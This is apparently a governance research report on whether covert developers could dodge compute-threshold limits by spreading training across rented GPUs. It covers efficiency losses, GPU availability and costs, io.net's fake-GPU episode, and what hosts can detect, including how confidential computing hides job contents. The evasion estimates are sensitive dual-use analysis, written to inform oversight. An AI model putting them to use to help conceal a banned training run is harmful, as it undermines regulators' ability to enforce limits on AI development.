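Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes how the company Macrocosmos tried a much larger model in 2026. Orion-100B had 100 billion parameters, and Macrocosmos split each of three copies across 16 GPUs. The company obtained the 48 GPUs, all Nvidia A100s (an older data-centre chip), one at a time from several providers in five US data centres. Compression made the activations 64 times smaller, and training ran about 65% as fast as it would have on GPUs in one place.

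Macrocosmos was in much the same position as a covert developer, since it paid for separate machines and coordinated them itself. But it stopped after two days to save money, having trained the model on only 1.1 billion word fragments. By a common rule of thumb, a model of this size needs about 2 trillion. Orion-100B shows that the system runs, but not that months of such training would produce a good model.

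### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

After pretraining, developers often improve a model through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts. The machines that do this don't need to exchange anything with each other, and they send back mostly text. They need a fairly recent copy of the model, but it can be several updates out of date, so a slow connection does less harm.

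*INTELLECT-2* (2025) put this into practice with a 32-billion-parameter model on a network that anyone could join. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, an existing public model. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes generated attempts, using four times as much computing power as the nodes that updated the model. Although Prime Intellect specialises in scattered training, it trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional centralised setting.

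Reinforcement learning needs a pretrained model to start from, but a covert developer could download one. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would therefore also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model. Reinforcement learning may also become a larger part of AI development. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects much of the computing in very large future runs to go into reinforcement learning and generating artificial training data, which are both easier to spread out than pretraining.

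### What scattered training costs

GPUs sit idle during exchanges, which wastes some computing power. INTELLECT-1's nodes trained for 38 minutes at a time. The exchange that followed typically took under two minutes when all the nodes were in the United States, more than six with Europe included and almost eight with Asia added. The GPUs were therefore busy 96% of the time when all the nodes were in the United States and 83% when they spanned all three regions.

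The larger drawback is that the model learns less from each operation. While the nodes train separately, their copies of the model diverge, and an average of several copies is usually a little worse than one model that learned from all the text. Charles and colleagues measured this by *loss*, the size of a model's prediction errors on text it has not seen. They trained models with up to 2.4 billion parameters as one, two, four or eight copies, and compared them with models trained the ordinary way.

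Training with eight copies raised the loss by 3.9% in the smallest model (35 million parameters), but by only 1.1% in the largest. Two copies did slightly better than ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters, and did so again in later tests at 4 and 10 billion. Four copies of the 10-billion-parameter model did 0.29% worse than ordinary training.

These small differences matter because loss falls very slowly as models grow. On the curve Charles and colleagues fitted for ordinary training, a model must be about 12% larger to make up a 1.1% difference in loss. A larger model also needs more text, so the total computing rises by about a quarter. The gap is wider in smaller models, or when the comparison is with DiLoCo on a single node, which did better than ordinary training.

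Epoch AI interprets the results as a 1.5-fold loss of effective computing power when going from one node to eight, and extends the pattern to 10,000 nodes. Going from one node to 10,000 takes about 4.4 eightfold increases, and 1.5 to the power of 4.4 is about 6. If the pattern holds, a run on 10,000 nodes would need about six times as many operations as a run in one place to produce an equally good model.

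Epoch AI calls this estimate naive, and nobody has tested anything close to 10,000 nodes. The estimate could be too high for large models, since the penalty shrank as models grew, or too low if thousands of copies interfere with each other in ways that eight do not.

A renter with eight-GPU servers would need fewer nodes for the smaller thresholds. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in about a month would take 1,000 H100s, or 125 such servers. By the same rough rule, the penalty is about 2.6-fold at 125 nodes, rising to about 4-fold for 10^25 FLOP in a month and 6-fold for 10^26. A developer willing to train for longer could use fewer nodes and reduce the penalty.

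Legal thresholds are based on the number of operations, regardless of how much the model learned from them. A scattered run of 10^25 FLOP on 1,250 nodes might produce a model no better than one from a 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP run in a data centre. To match the model from a 10^25 FLOP run in a data centre, a developer would have to hide a computation several times larger.

### The largest runs so far

A standard estimate of the total computing in a pretraining run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is 6 × parameters × word fragments processed. The table applies this formula to four runs. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%.

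| Run | Parameters | Word fragments | Approximate FLOP | Who took part | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 30 providers, with up to 14 nodes at once | 32.7% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Participants approved by the organisers | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70 participants, with up to 20 contributing at once | 67.1% |
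| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 GPUs from several providers | Not a finished model |

A large training run over the internet can produce a poor model. INTELLECT-1 took 42 days to train and scored 37.5% on a version of the MMLU exam that shows the model some examples first. That was slightly above LLaMA-7B, a smaller model that Meta trained on the same amount of text, and well below LLaMA-13B. Nous Research trained Consilience on its Psyche network. Lidin and colleagues tested a version from its first run, and it did no better than guessing on MMLU.

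Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence for the second premise. It scored slightly higher on MMLU than LLaMA-2-70B and K2, two conventionally trained models of about the same size, although both were trained on more text. It did worse than both on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two tests of everyday reasoning. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the three models differed in their data and training recipes, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of training on scattered GPUs.

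LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023. In *ImportAI 449* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that people would have enjoyed using a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

Each participant in the Covenant-72B run had to supply at least eight B200s, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz. With 20 participants contributing, the run used at least 160 B200s, equal to about 360 H100s by the measure in the November export rule. The run shows that a few hundred powerful GPUs in separate servers can train one model, but not that thousands of home computers can.

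Covenant-72B's reported connection speeds are also hard to reconcile with its reported timings. The nodes trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates in only 70 seconds, reportedly with downloads of at most 500 megabits a second. But each compressed update was about 2 gigabytes, and every node downloaded the updates of up to 19 others, which would take about ten minutes at that speed. The timings fit if the speeds were in mega*bytes* a second, which would make them eight times faster. With the slower links, the GPUs would have been busy about two-thirds of the time instead of 94.5%. A renter could accept that, but Covenant-72B may be weaker evidence for training over home connections than it first appears.

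This design also becomes harder to run as it grows, because every node downloads an update from every other node. With 1,000 nodes, each would download about 2 terabytes per round. Other designs avoid this. INTELLECT-1's nodes passed partial averages around a ring, so the amount each node sent hardly depended on the number of nodes. In *SPICE* (2026), a method from November, nodes exchange compressed updates only with selected neighbours, which change from round to round. Its illustration uses only 16 copies of a model, far fewer than 1,000.

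Nodes that disappear are another problem. INTELLECT-1's training continued smoothly when machines left one at a time, but when 4 of 12 nodes dropped out together, the team had to go back to a saved version of the model. Covenant-72B had spare participants, with an average of about 24 active in each round and the software using the work of about 17. Because anyone could join, the software also checked for poor or suspicious work, and it rejected some participants' work for that reason. A renter would choose the machines and so could manage with fewer spares, but would have to pay for them.

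### Claims of larger runs

0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputes Covenant-72B's record. It says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025, over connections of 1 gigabit a second. But a parameter count is weak evidence of how much computing went into training. Orion-100B had more parameters than Covenant-72B but used about 1/700 as much computing. In March 2026, 0G Labs began retraining its model in public and promised to release the finished model with test results.

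The team behind Covenant-72B later left Bittensor. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that its successors on the same sub-network announced a trillion-parameter run. By August they had released only a 10-billion-parameter model, which came from a competition to improve models that Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I* describes. As of December 2026, Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest finished public run by total compute. A successful covert run would not be public, so the public runs give only a lower bound on what is possible.

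### How fast the runs are growing

Epoch AI found that the computing used in decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The largest runs in data centres grew about 5-fold a year, but were still about 1,000 times larger at the end of 2025. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doesn't expect this, because it doubts that these projects can gather enough GPUs.

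Growth since 2024 looks slower. INTELLECT-1 finished in November 2024, and Covenant-72B followed in March 2026 with eight times as much computing. That is about fivefold growth a year, no faster than at the frontier. If nobody has finished a larger run since, the record is now nine months old. A handful of runs can't establish a trend, but these give little support to the idea that internet training is quickly catching up with the frontier.

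The 20-fold rate is also a poor guide to what a covert developer could do. Public projects depend on volunteers, sponsors and token rewards, so their size partly reflects how many people want to join. Someone with enough money could rent more machines than any of these projects attracted, if the marketplaces have them. A covert developer also doesn't need to catch up with the frontier, because the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP is fixed. Training Covenant-72B already took about half that much compute.

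### Whether much larger runs are practical

Epoch AI doesn't think slow connections will limit decentralised training anytime soon. It points out that INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available techniques, local steps and 8-bit numbers. Using 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the numbers would make each exchange eight times smaller, which leaves room for a model eight times larger. Developers usually increase the amount of training text in proportion to the model's size, so the larger model would use about 64 times more computing. Overlapping the exchanges with training could double the model's size, for another factor of four. Together these changes would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25.

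Epoch AI acknowledges that some of these techniques may fail at larger scales or in combination. Covenant-72B has since supported part of the argument by combining local steps with even stronger compression on a model seven times larger than INTELLECT-1. It didn't test the whole argument, because it used about the same amount of text and so only eight times the computing.

Others in the industry are much more sceptical. Cruz recalls a debate in San Francisco in October 2025 at which a leading researcher, whom he doesn't name, said that scattered pretraining was "like fighting gravity". Cruz disagrees, but says that many in the field share this view. He sees no practical way to train a frontier model with methods that put a full copy of the model on every node, because he expects little benefit beyond a couple of dozen nodes. He has an interest in saying this, because Macrocosmos is developing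 the main alternative, which splits the model across nodes.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Epoch AI asks whether scattered training can work, and it agrees that large companies are unlikely to use it over the internet because they can build more efficient data centres. Google still continues to develop the methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that keeps going when some hardware fails and can mix different kinds of chip. These abilities are useful to a company that wants to combine its own data centres or reuse older machines, and they would be just as useful to someone renting GPUs from strangers.

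A two- or threefold loss of efficiency is a good reason for a company that can train openly to stay in a data centre, but a developer who must hide has to weigh that loss against the risk of discovery. The sceptics' case is therefore stronger as a prediction about the industry than as a reason to dismiss covert training.

The evidence gets weaker at each higher compute threshold. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about twice the compute of Covenant-72B, and nothing in the public results suggests that it would fail for technical reasons. A run of 10^25 needs about 20 times as much. Known methods could plausibly manage that, but finishing in a reasonable time would take many more nodes, each holding a full copy of the model, than anyone has used for pretraining. At 10^26, more than 200 times Covenant-72B, the evidence is almost entirely projections. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*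 (Rahman, 2026) concludes from a simulation that developers could evade compute thresholds with small, scattered nodes, but the simulation extrapolates far beyond any scale tested so far.

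## How many GPUs a renter could actually obtain

Even if the training methods work, a covert developer needs hundreds or thousands of suitable GPUs and has to keep them for months. Some GPU networks advertise far more than that, but an advertised total is a poor guide to what one customer could rent. "Capacity" can mean four different things:

- *Advertised* GPUs are all those that a network lists or claims to have.
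- *Verified* GPUs have passed some test that they exist.
- *Idle* GPUs are real, and nobody is renting them at the moment.
- *Obtainable* GPUs are those that one renter could hold for months without pushing up the price.

The third premise depends on how many GPUs a renter can obtain, but networks usually publicise how many are advertised or verified. The difference can be large, as it was at io.net in 2024.

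### The fake GPUs on io.net

io.net raised $30 million in March 2024, at a valuation of $1 billion. It had not issued its token yet, but it was running a rewards programme for GPU owners, and many people expected an *airdrop*, a free handout of tokens to early participants. Owners could earn rewards for making GPUs available, even if no customer rented them.

Some participants therefore claimed to have GPUs that did not exist. This is a form of *Sybil attack*, in which one person poses as many participants. IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*, a set of notes from that spring, describes an early case at io.net. The io.net team sent heavy jobs to the machines it suspected, and the fake ones failed because they had no processor to run them.

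The problem soon grew much larger. On 28 April io.net's founder and chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, published a post-mortem, which The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* quotes. He wrote that some 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect to the network about ten days earlier. The company spent days blocking them while the attackers looked for new ways in. According to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*, some people were selling virtual GPUs that passed for real ones. Others used leaked user IDs to make fake machines appear on io.net's explorer, the public page that lists its hardware.

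On 27 April Martin Shkreli, a former drug-company executive active in cryptocurrency, asked on X how many GPUs io.net really had. The news site Chainspot reproduces his four answers: 7,648 when he tried to rent them, 11,107 when he counted the explorer's entries by hand, and two totals he couldn't explain, 69,415 and 564,306. An io.net executive hinted that Shkreli had an ulterior motive, replying to a post that claimed he might launch a competing product.

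Shadid's own figures were close to Shkreli's two lower ones. The network had recently listed more than half a million nodes. io.net's tests reduced this to 120,000 "verified" nodes, but cheaters had inflated that number too. Shadid settled on a count of about 12,000 GPUs that were real, active and able to work in a cluster.

Active GPU connections fell from about 600,000 to about 10,000 during the episode. ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024) explains that a security update also cut off real machines until their owners restarted and updated the software. The drop therefore overstates how many machines were fake, though Solana Compass' *io.net*, a directory page on the company, uses it as that measure. Shadid's 12,000 is the better estimate, although it too comes from the company.

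Very few of those 12,000 GPUs can have been busy. io.net's chief strategy officer said at the time that the network served "tens of thousands of compute hours per month". If he meant GPU-hours, even 100,000 a month would keep only about 137 GPUs busy around the clock. Owners had much more to gain from being on the list than from serving customers.

### Why totals still mislead

io.net has since made cheating harder. Its dashboard began to show connected and verified machines separately, as Cryptonews' *Io.net CEO Details Recent Sybil Attack and New Security Measures* reports. According to Solana Compass, a machine must now pass an hourly test of its speed to earn rewards, and its owner must deposit IO tokens, 16,000 of them for a server with eight H100s. An owner who fakes hardware can lose part of the deposit.

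io.net's GPU total has nevertheless returned to a very high level. The newsletter Own Your Mind cites 327,000 verified GPUs in more than 138 countries, but notes that io.net runs the verification itself. Hosts still earn tokens for passing the test, so much of the old incentive remains. Own Your Mind found in June 2026 that customer purchases recorded on-chain equaled only about 3% of what io.net paid its hosts.

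In October 2026 io.net said it had delivered more than 34 million compute hours. If one compute hour means one GPU for one hour, and io.net delivered all of them after its token launched in June 2024, then customers rented an average of about 1,700 GPUs at a time, or 0.5% of the verified total.

Much of io.net's verified GPU total is more likely to be weaker cards, or machines that are not really free to rent, than idle H100s. An H100 rented for well over $2 an hour throughout most of 2026, so owners who left many of them idle would be giving up good money.

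Weaker cards are a poor substitute for H100s in a training run. A gaming card such as the RTX 4090 has about a sixth of an H100's peak speed in the usual training format, and too little memory for a full copy of a large model. Pluralis split a model across such cards, but the model was only about a tenth the size of Covenant-72B. Six thousand RTX 4090s in private homes are therefore much less useful to a covert developer than a thousand H100s in servers, despite having roughly the same combined peak speed.

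Adding up the networks' totals would also count some machines twice, because Render supplies some of io.net's hardware and someone who rents a cluster from a data centre may sublet part of it.

In *GPU.net*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel tried to rent from a marketplace that advertised 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers. It offered H100s at $2.15 an hour, but every attempt to book an H200 or the faster SXM version of the H100 ended in an error. The reviewers eventually got one H100 of the slower PCIe type and a machine with two L40S chips, which are less powerful still. The few failed bookings show that a customer could not simply order from the advertised stock, though they can't show how many GPUs the marketplace had.

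### What is known about six networks

Akash Network has the most useful figures because its dashboard separates GPUs in use from those available. A copy of the dashboard from late 2024 shows 645 GPUs, 427 of them in use. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, a machine-written summary of a report by the research firm Messari, gives an average capacity of 334 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, with 84 in use. Both numbers had fallen by more than half in three months.

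These figures are a little uncertain. The summary gives a utilisation rate of 33.7%, but 84 out of 334 is 25%, and it is unclear whether "available capacity" includes GPUs already in use. AMBCrypto (2026) reported 217 available GPUs and 61 active providers in mid-2026. By any of these counts, Akash had a few hundred GPUs across all types.

Powerful GPUs were already hard to obtain before or around the time of this decline in capacity. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *Akash Network*, saw many consumer cards on offer but could not get an H100 or H200. They then requested an RTX 4090 and gave up after a few hours without a bid. According to a 2026 engineering proposal on the website Polkachu, Akash also gave renters no trustworthy on-chain sign that a provider was authentic when they chose one.

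The table also includes Salad, which rents out the GPUs in people's gaming PCs. In *GPU Cloud Reviews*, SemiAnalysis rates Akash, Aethir and Salad as "Underperforming". Vast.ai is one step higher, in the lowest category that SemiAnalysis recommends. No independent count of GPUs appears to exist for Aethir, Render, Salad or Vast.ai.

| Service | GPUs claimed | GPUs measured | Chips and availability |
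|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | – | 334, with 84 in use (average, early 2026) | Many consumer cards; testers could not get an H100, H200 or RTX 4090 |
| io.net | 327,000 "verified" by the company | No independent count; about 12,000 by the company's own count in April 2024 | Chip mix unclear; roughly 1,700 rented on average, going by the company's claimed hours |
| Aethir | – | No independent count | Data-centre GPUs for AI and gaming; customers must apply |
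| Render | – | No independent count | Built for 3D graphics; also supplies io.net |
| Salad | – | No independent count | Mostly gaming cards |
| Vast.ai | – | No independent count | Consumer and data-centre cards; single machines at once, clusters only on request |

The last entry suggests a difficulty for anyone who wants to stay anonymous, since a large order is more likely than a small one to involve a conversation with the company. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Vast.ai* that they rented a single machine in Czechia without trouble but were unable to try a cluster, which customers have to request. Staff also set up the larger clusters at io.net.

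### How many GPUs a large run needs

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 6.9 million GPU-hours. To finish in 90 days, or 2,160 hours, a developer would need about 3,200 H100s.

In mid-October 2026, one index of completed rentals put the price of renting an H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price in a sample of 36 listings was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The latest figure, from 28 November, is $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, 6.9 million GPU-hours cost about $20 million.

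Scattering the GPUs raises the bill, because each operation then teaches the model less. By Epoch AI's naive estimate from the previous section, every eightfold increase in the number of nodes reduces effective computing power 1.5-fold. For N nodes, the loss is N^0.195. If each node is a server with eight GPUs, the number of GPUs needed, G, satisfies

G = G₀ × (G / 8)^0.195,

where G₀ is the number needed without any loss. G appears on both sides because making up for the loss takes more servers, and these increase the loss again. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, G₀ is 3,215 and G comes out at about 13,700.

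The table gives the results for all three thresholds, assuming 90 days of training and $2.95 an hour. In each row, the scattered run produces a model as good as the one from a single data centre.

| Run in one data centre | H100s in one place | Cost | H100s in scattered servers | Efficiency loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | $2 million | 790 | 2.4-fold | $5 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | $20 million | 13,700 | 4.3-fold | $88 million |
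| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | $205 million | 240,000 | 7.5-fold | $1.5 billion |

A developer who could accept a weaker model would need only 3,200 scattered GPUs to perform 10^25 operations in the same time. The estimates for matching a data-centre model are rough, especially in the bottom row, which assumes 30,000 nodes. The costs leave out spare machines, failed attempts, the time GPUs spend waiting for data, and the smaller experiments that developers do before a large training run.

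The developer could reduce both the number of GPUs and the cost considerably by training for longer or renting larger clusters. A scattered run matching 10^25 FLOP would need about 2,500 GPUs and cost $63 million if it lasted 360 days instead of 90, partly because using fewer nodes reduces the efficiency loss. Renting clusters of 64 GPUs instead of single servers would reduce the 90-day run to 8,300 GPUs and $53 million. Either choice makes it more likely that someone notices the run or identifies the renter.

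### Whether the market could supply them

Akash alone could not support even the smallest of these runs. In early 2026 its entire network had about as many GPUs as a 10^24 FLOP run needs when they are all in one place, and most of them were apparently the wrong type. Spreading the run across locations would take more than twice as many GPUs and cost about $5 million, roughly the total that Javed reports customers had spent on Akash by then.

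How many GPUs a renter could obtain from io.net depends on the types of GPU among its 327,000. If 5% of them were idle H100s, a renter could find enough for a scattered training run matching 10^25 FLOP. But that run would take about 30 million GPU-hours, and io.net claims to have delivered only 34 million compute hours to all its customers combined. A run matching 10^24 FLOP would take 1.7 million GPU-hours, which is a large but plausible order.

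A renter could also combine several marketplaces and ordinary cloud companies, but their GPUs belong to the same wider market, which has been tight. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes a search for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026. Half the providers contacted had sold out, and most said they had no GPUs of this generation coming off contract. The smallest run in the table would take five orders of that size if the GPUs were in one place, or twelve if they were scattered. A scattered run matching 10^25 FLOP would take more than 200.

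The shortage is worse for a buyer who wants GPUs for only a few months. According to SemiAnalysis, most rentals by value run on longer contracts, and large cloud companies prefer customers who commit for at least a year. AI companies were renewing their contracts for older chips. Short-term renters often get whatever capacity is left over. Some large providers had stopped renting out single servers, which makes it harder to collect machines one at a time.

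A large order can also exhaust the supply or raise the price. Cloud companies tend to keep their on-demand prices fixed for long periods, so a buyer would find GPUs sold out before prices rose. On Akash, where hosts bid for each order, a renter who has taken the cheapest offers has to accept more expensive ones. Renting hundreds of GPUs would therefore cost more per GPU than renting one.

The market showed little sign of easing later in the year. The price of a one-year H100 contract had already risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that by autumn, rental prices were 35% higher than in January for H100s and 160% higher for H200s. Such shortages can end, and a glut of H100s would make the third premise much easier to satisfy.

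A patient developer could also begin with a few servers and add others as they came free, because nodes can join a low-communication run after it has started. With enough time and several suppliers, 320 to 790 H100s look obtainable, though probably not from token marketplaces alone. Thousands would be much harder to get quickly and quietly. To reach 10^26 FLOP, the scattered run would need 240,000 GPUs, close to the 300,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributed to one of the world's largest data centres at the end of 2025.

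### How far the networks could grow

Today's networks may be small because few people have needed larger ones. Epoch AI's analysis of how much computing power decentralised training projects could eventually gather starts with the world's supply of AI chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which was about 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The largest data centres each held less than 2% of this. Even 13,700 GPUs are less than a thousandth of the total, so a covert developer would be limited by access to chips rather than by how many exist.

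Epoch AI then looks at two projects that pooled computing power from many owners. One of them, Folding@home, lets volunteers donate their computers' idle time to protein simulations. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP a second, roughly what 6,000 H100s deliver at 40% of their peak speed. A network that sustained that rate for 100 days could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The other project is Bitcoin, whose *miners* run machines that compete to add blocks to its ledger and earn new coins. Epoch AI values this equipment at about $30 billion by multiplying the network's computing rate by the cost per unit of computing capacity. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, which could do a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

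Epoch AI concludes from these cases that the largest decentralised training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. If they also trained for longer, their runs could be 50 to 5,000 times larger than those so far. The lower end would be enough for 10^25 FLOP and the upper end for well over 10^26.

The range depends heavily on the starting point. Epoch AI puts the speed of Templar, the largest active network it found, at 9 × 10^17 FLOP a second. Folding@home's peak was less than three times that, and the $30 billion data centre would be about 400 times as fast as Templar, so the range measured from Templar is closer to 3- to 400-fold. Templar's figure may be too high, though. About 160 B200s contributed to Covenant-72B at any one time, and at the efficiency assumed here they would deliver only about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP a second. Starting from that number gives a range much nearer to Epoch AI's.

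Neither project is a close match for a secret renter. Folding@home peaked in 2020, when huge numbers of people wanted to help with COVID-19 research, and a covert developer can't make that kind of public appeal. Protein simulations also split into pieces that home computers can work on separately, whereas the nodes in a pretraining run have to keep combining their results.

Bitcoin grew by publicly promising to pay anyone who joined, and miners bought specialised machines over many years to earn that reward. Those machines cannot train an AI model, so the $30 billion is a measure of how much investment a reward can attract, not of how much existing hardware could be repurposed. A token network could make a similar promise to GPU owners, but it would have to advertise, and io.net's experience suggests that some of the people who signed up would not have any GPUs.

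Unlike volunteer projects, a renter with money can pay data centres for their best machines, but must compete for them with AI companies that sign contracts for years and pay part of the price in advance. SemiAnalysis, whose business includes helping such companies find GPUs, had trouble finding 64. That is probably a better guide to what an unknown customer could have obtained in early 2026 than the size of either network.

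## What the owners of the machines can see

A covert training run would use servers that belong to other people, who might notice what their machines were doing. The fourth premise is that no owner notices, or that no owner reports it.

A covert developer must hide who they are, what the job is, and that many separate jobs form one training run. Others can discover one of these facts without the rest. A payment company may know the renter's name but nothing about the model, while a host may find a half-trained language model on its disk without knowing whose it is. The connection between the jobs would matter especially under a ban on large runs, because no single job would be large enough to break the ban.

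### What a host sees on an ordinary machine

Marketplaces usually run a renter's job in a *container*, a package of software that the operating system keeps apart from other programs on the machine. This protects customers from each other, but not from the host. *Pod Security*, a guide for renters from the Bittensor-based marketplace Lium, warns that the host of an ordinary machine can read a renter's files and settings, search the memory, watch unencrypted network traffic and alter the container. Lium calls this a basic property of containers, not a bug.

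A host who looked could learn a great deal, because the training software, the text and the model are all on the machine. If the node holds a full copy of the model, the host can easily work out the number of parameters from the storage it takes up. For example, 72 billion parameters take up 144 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The settings may also show how much text the developer plans to use and how many other nodes take part. With that information, the host could estimate the run's total FLOP.

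Hosts can see some signs of training from outside the container, because they supply the electricity and the internet connection. An eight-GPU H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, and training keeps it near that level for weeks. A busy chatbot may do the same, so high power use alone is weak evidence of training. Low-communication training has a more unusual pattern. INTELLECT-1's nodes paused to exchange data after every 38 minutes of training. A participant in the Covenant-72B run could download some 2.6 terabytes a day, in bursts about 21 minutes apart. A host who measured both power and traffic might see power fall as traffic rose, at regular intervals, day and night.

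The host can also see which internet addresses the machine contacts. If the nodes exchange data directly, those addresses lead to other rented machines. Kryś and colleagues suggest that the addresses and the volume of data could reveal a training run split among several providers, but they think a developer could probably disguise the regular traffic pattern. Each provider also sees only its own connections. A host's traffic records would probably be more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one.

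Hosts have little reason to inspect the jobs running on their machines. Osuri writes in *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash* that protection against prying hosts used to rest partly on the assumption that they lacked the time or incentive to inspect containers. Some marketplaces also forbid inspection. Under Lium's *Rental Workload Privacy*, hosts who look into a rented job without permission have faced a permanent ban since 19 August 2026. TensorDock's *Supplier Hosting Agreement* makes hosts liable for losses if they disclose customer data. These rules are meant to protect ordinary customers' privacy, but they also discourage the people best placed to discover a covert run.

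### What the marketplace and outsiders see

A marketplace operator can connect the jobs more easily, because it sees every server that one account rents. What else it knows varies by marketplace. Targon, a GPU platform run by Manifold Labs, coordinates the set-up, scheduling and checking of machines that belong to anonymous hosts. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Targon records each machine's internet address and regularly confirms that the machine is still running properly. These records would help an investigator locate the hardware even if the operator could not read the jobs. Akash has no company handling every rental, but its public ledger provides some of the same information.

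Operators may learn something about the renter too. Lium's *Export Control and Sanctions Policy* promises thorough checks to keep out sanctioned parties and users in embargoed countries, which requires at least some information about who and where the customers are. Vast.ai's *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* describes compiling documents on the identity, ownership and source of funds of the data centres that supply its vetted "secure cloud", so an investigator who suspected a training run there would at least know whom to question.

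Some operators also look for misuse. The rental platform GPUhub monitors the content of public services that customers run on its machines, and reserves the right to report suspected crimes to the police. This monitoring would catch an illegal website more easily than a training run, which doesn't need a public page.

None of these operators sees what a customer rents elsewhere unless they share their records, voluntarily or under a legal duty.

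Outsiders see much less, except where a network publishes its orders. Nvidia's *Exploring the Case of Super Protocol with Self-Sovereign AI* describes a marketplace where anyone can see orders and providers on a blockchain, but the parties are anonymous and the contents of the orders are confidential. A single order can use machines from several providers. The public record could therefore show that the machines were working together without revealing the renter's name or the job.

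### How confidential computing changes this

Ordinary encryption protects data stored on a disk or crossing a network, but a machine has to decrypt the data to compute with it. *Confidential computing* protects data during computation as well. The main processor encrypts a rented virtual machine's memory with keys that even the server's owner cannot read.

GPUs need their own protection. Akash Network's *Confidential Compute via Kata Containers*, a technical specification from July 2026, explains that data is encrypted as it travels between the processor and the GPU. The GPU's memory stays unencrypted because it sits in the same package as the chip and the design treats it as physically secure. Data that passes between GPUs over NVLink is also unencrypted on H100s and H200s, but the newer Blackwell chips encrypt it.

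A renter also needs evidence that a distant machine really has these protections. *Remote attestation* provides it. On Targon it works as follows:

1. Targon prepares an operating system for the host, encrypts the disk and leaves the key with a separate key service.
2. The host starts the machine. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the start-up software and signs it with a key that derives from a secret built into the chip.
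3. Intel's verification service checks the signature, and the key service compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
4. If everything matches, the key service releases the key and the disk unlocks. If someone has altered the start-up software, the disk stays encrypted.

The machine repeats the check about every 72 minutes and includes a signed report from its GPUs. It must use the same internet address each time. If the address changes, both the host and the renter permanently lose access to that virtual machine.

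Osuri notes that requesting a confidential machine does not prove that the renter got one, and Akash was still building tools to make attestation part of a normal rental. On Lium, attestation covers the host's machine but not the renter's software, so a successful check gives no information about the job.

The table compares what a host can see with and without confidential computing.

| | Ordinary machine | Confidential machine |
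|---|---|---|
| Model, training text and code in memory | Visible | Hidden |
| Name of the software image | Visible | Probably still visible on Akash, where the host receives it with the job's instructions |
| The GPU's performance counters | Visible | Switched off |
| Length of the rental | Visible | Visible |
| Electricity use | Visible | Visible |
| Volume of traffic and addresses contacted | Visible | Visible |

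Confidential computing therefore protects the contents of a job much better than it hides the links between jobs. A host could still notice bursts of traffic every half hour, but could no longer open the files to learn what the bursts meant.

### Who offers it, and what it costs

Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists three generations of data-centre chips that support confidential computing: Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Rubin. According to Lium's *Confidential Virtual Machine (CVM)*, gaming cards do not support it, and the server also needs a suitable main processor. A training run on thousands of home GPUs, like the one Pluralis organised, could not use confidential computing.

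Several marketplaces offered confidential computing in 2026, including Targon, Lium, Super Protocol and, from late July, Akash. But Osuri warned renters that capacity was at an early stage and that they might receive no bids. Spheron, another GPU provider, offers confidential mode only on reserved contracts, not in its on-demand marketplace. Lium rewards the owner of an idle eight-GPU H200 or B200 server only if the server offers confidential computing or one of two other features. Lium had not yet verified that several Blackwell GPUs could work together in this mode.

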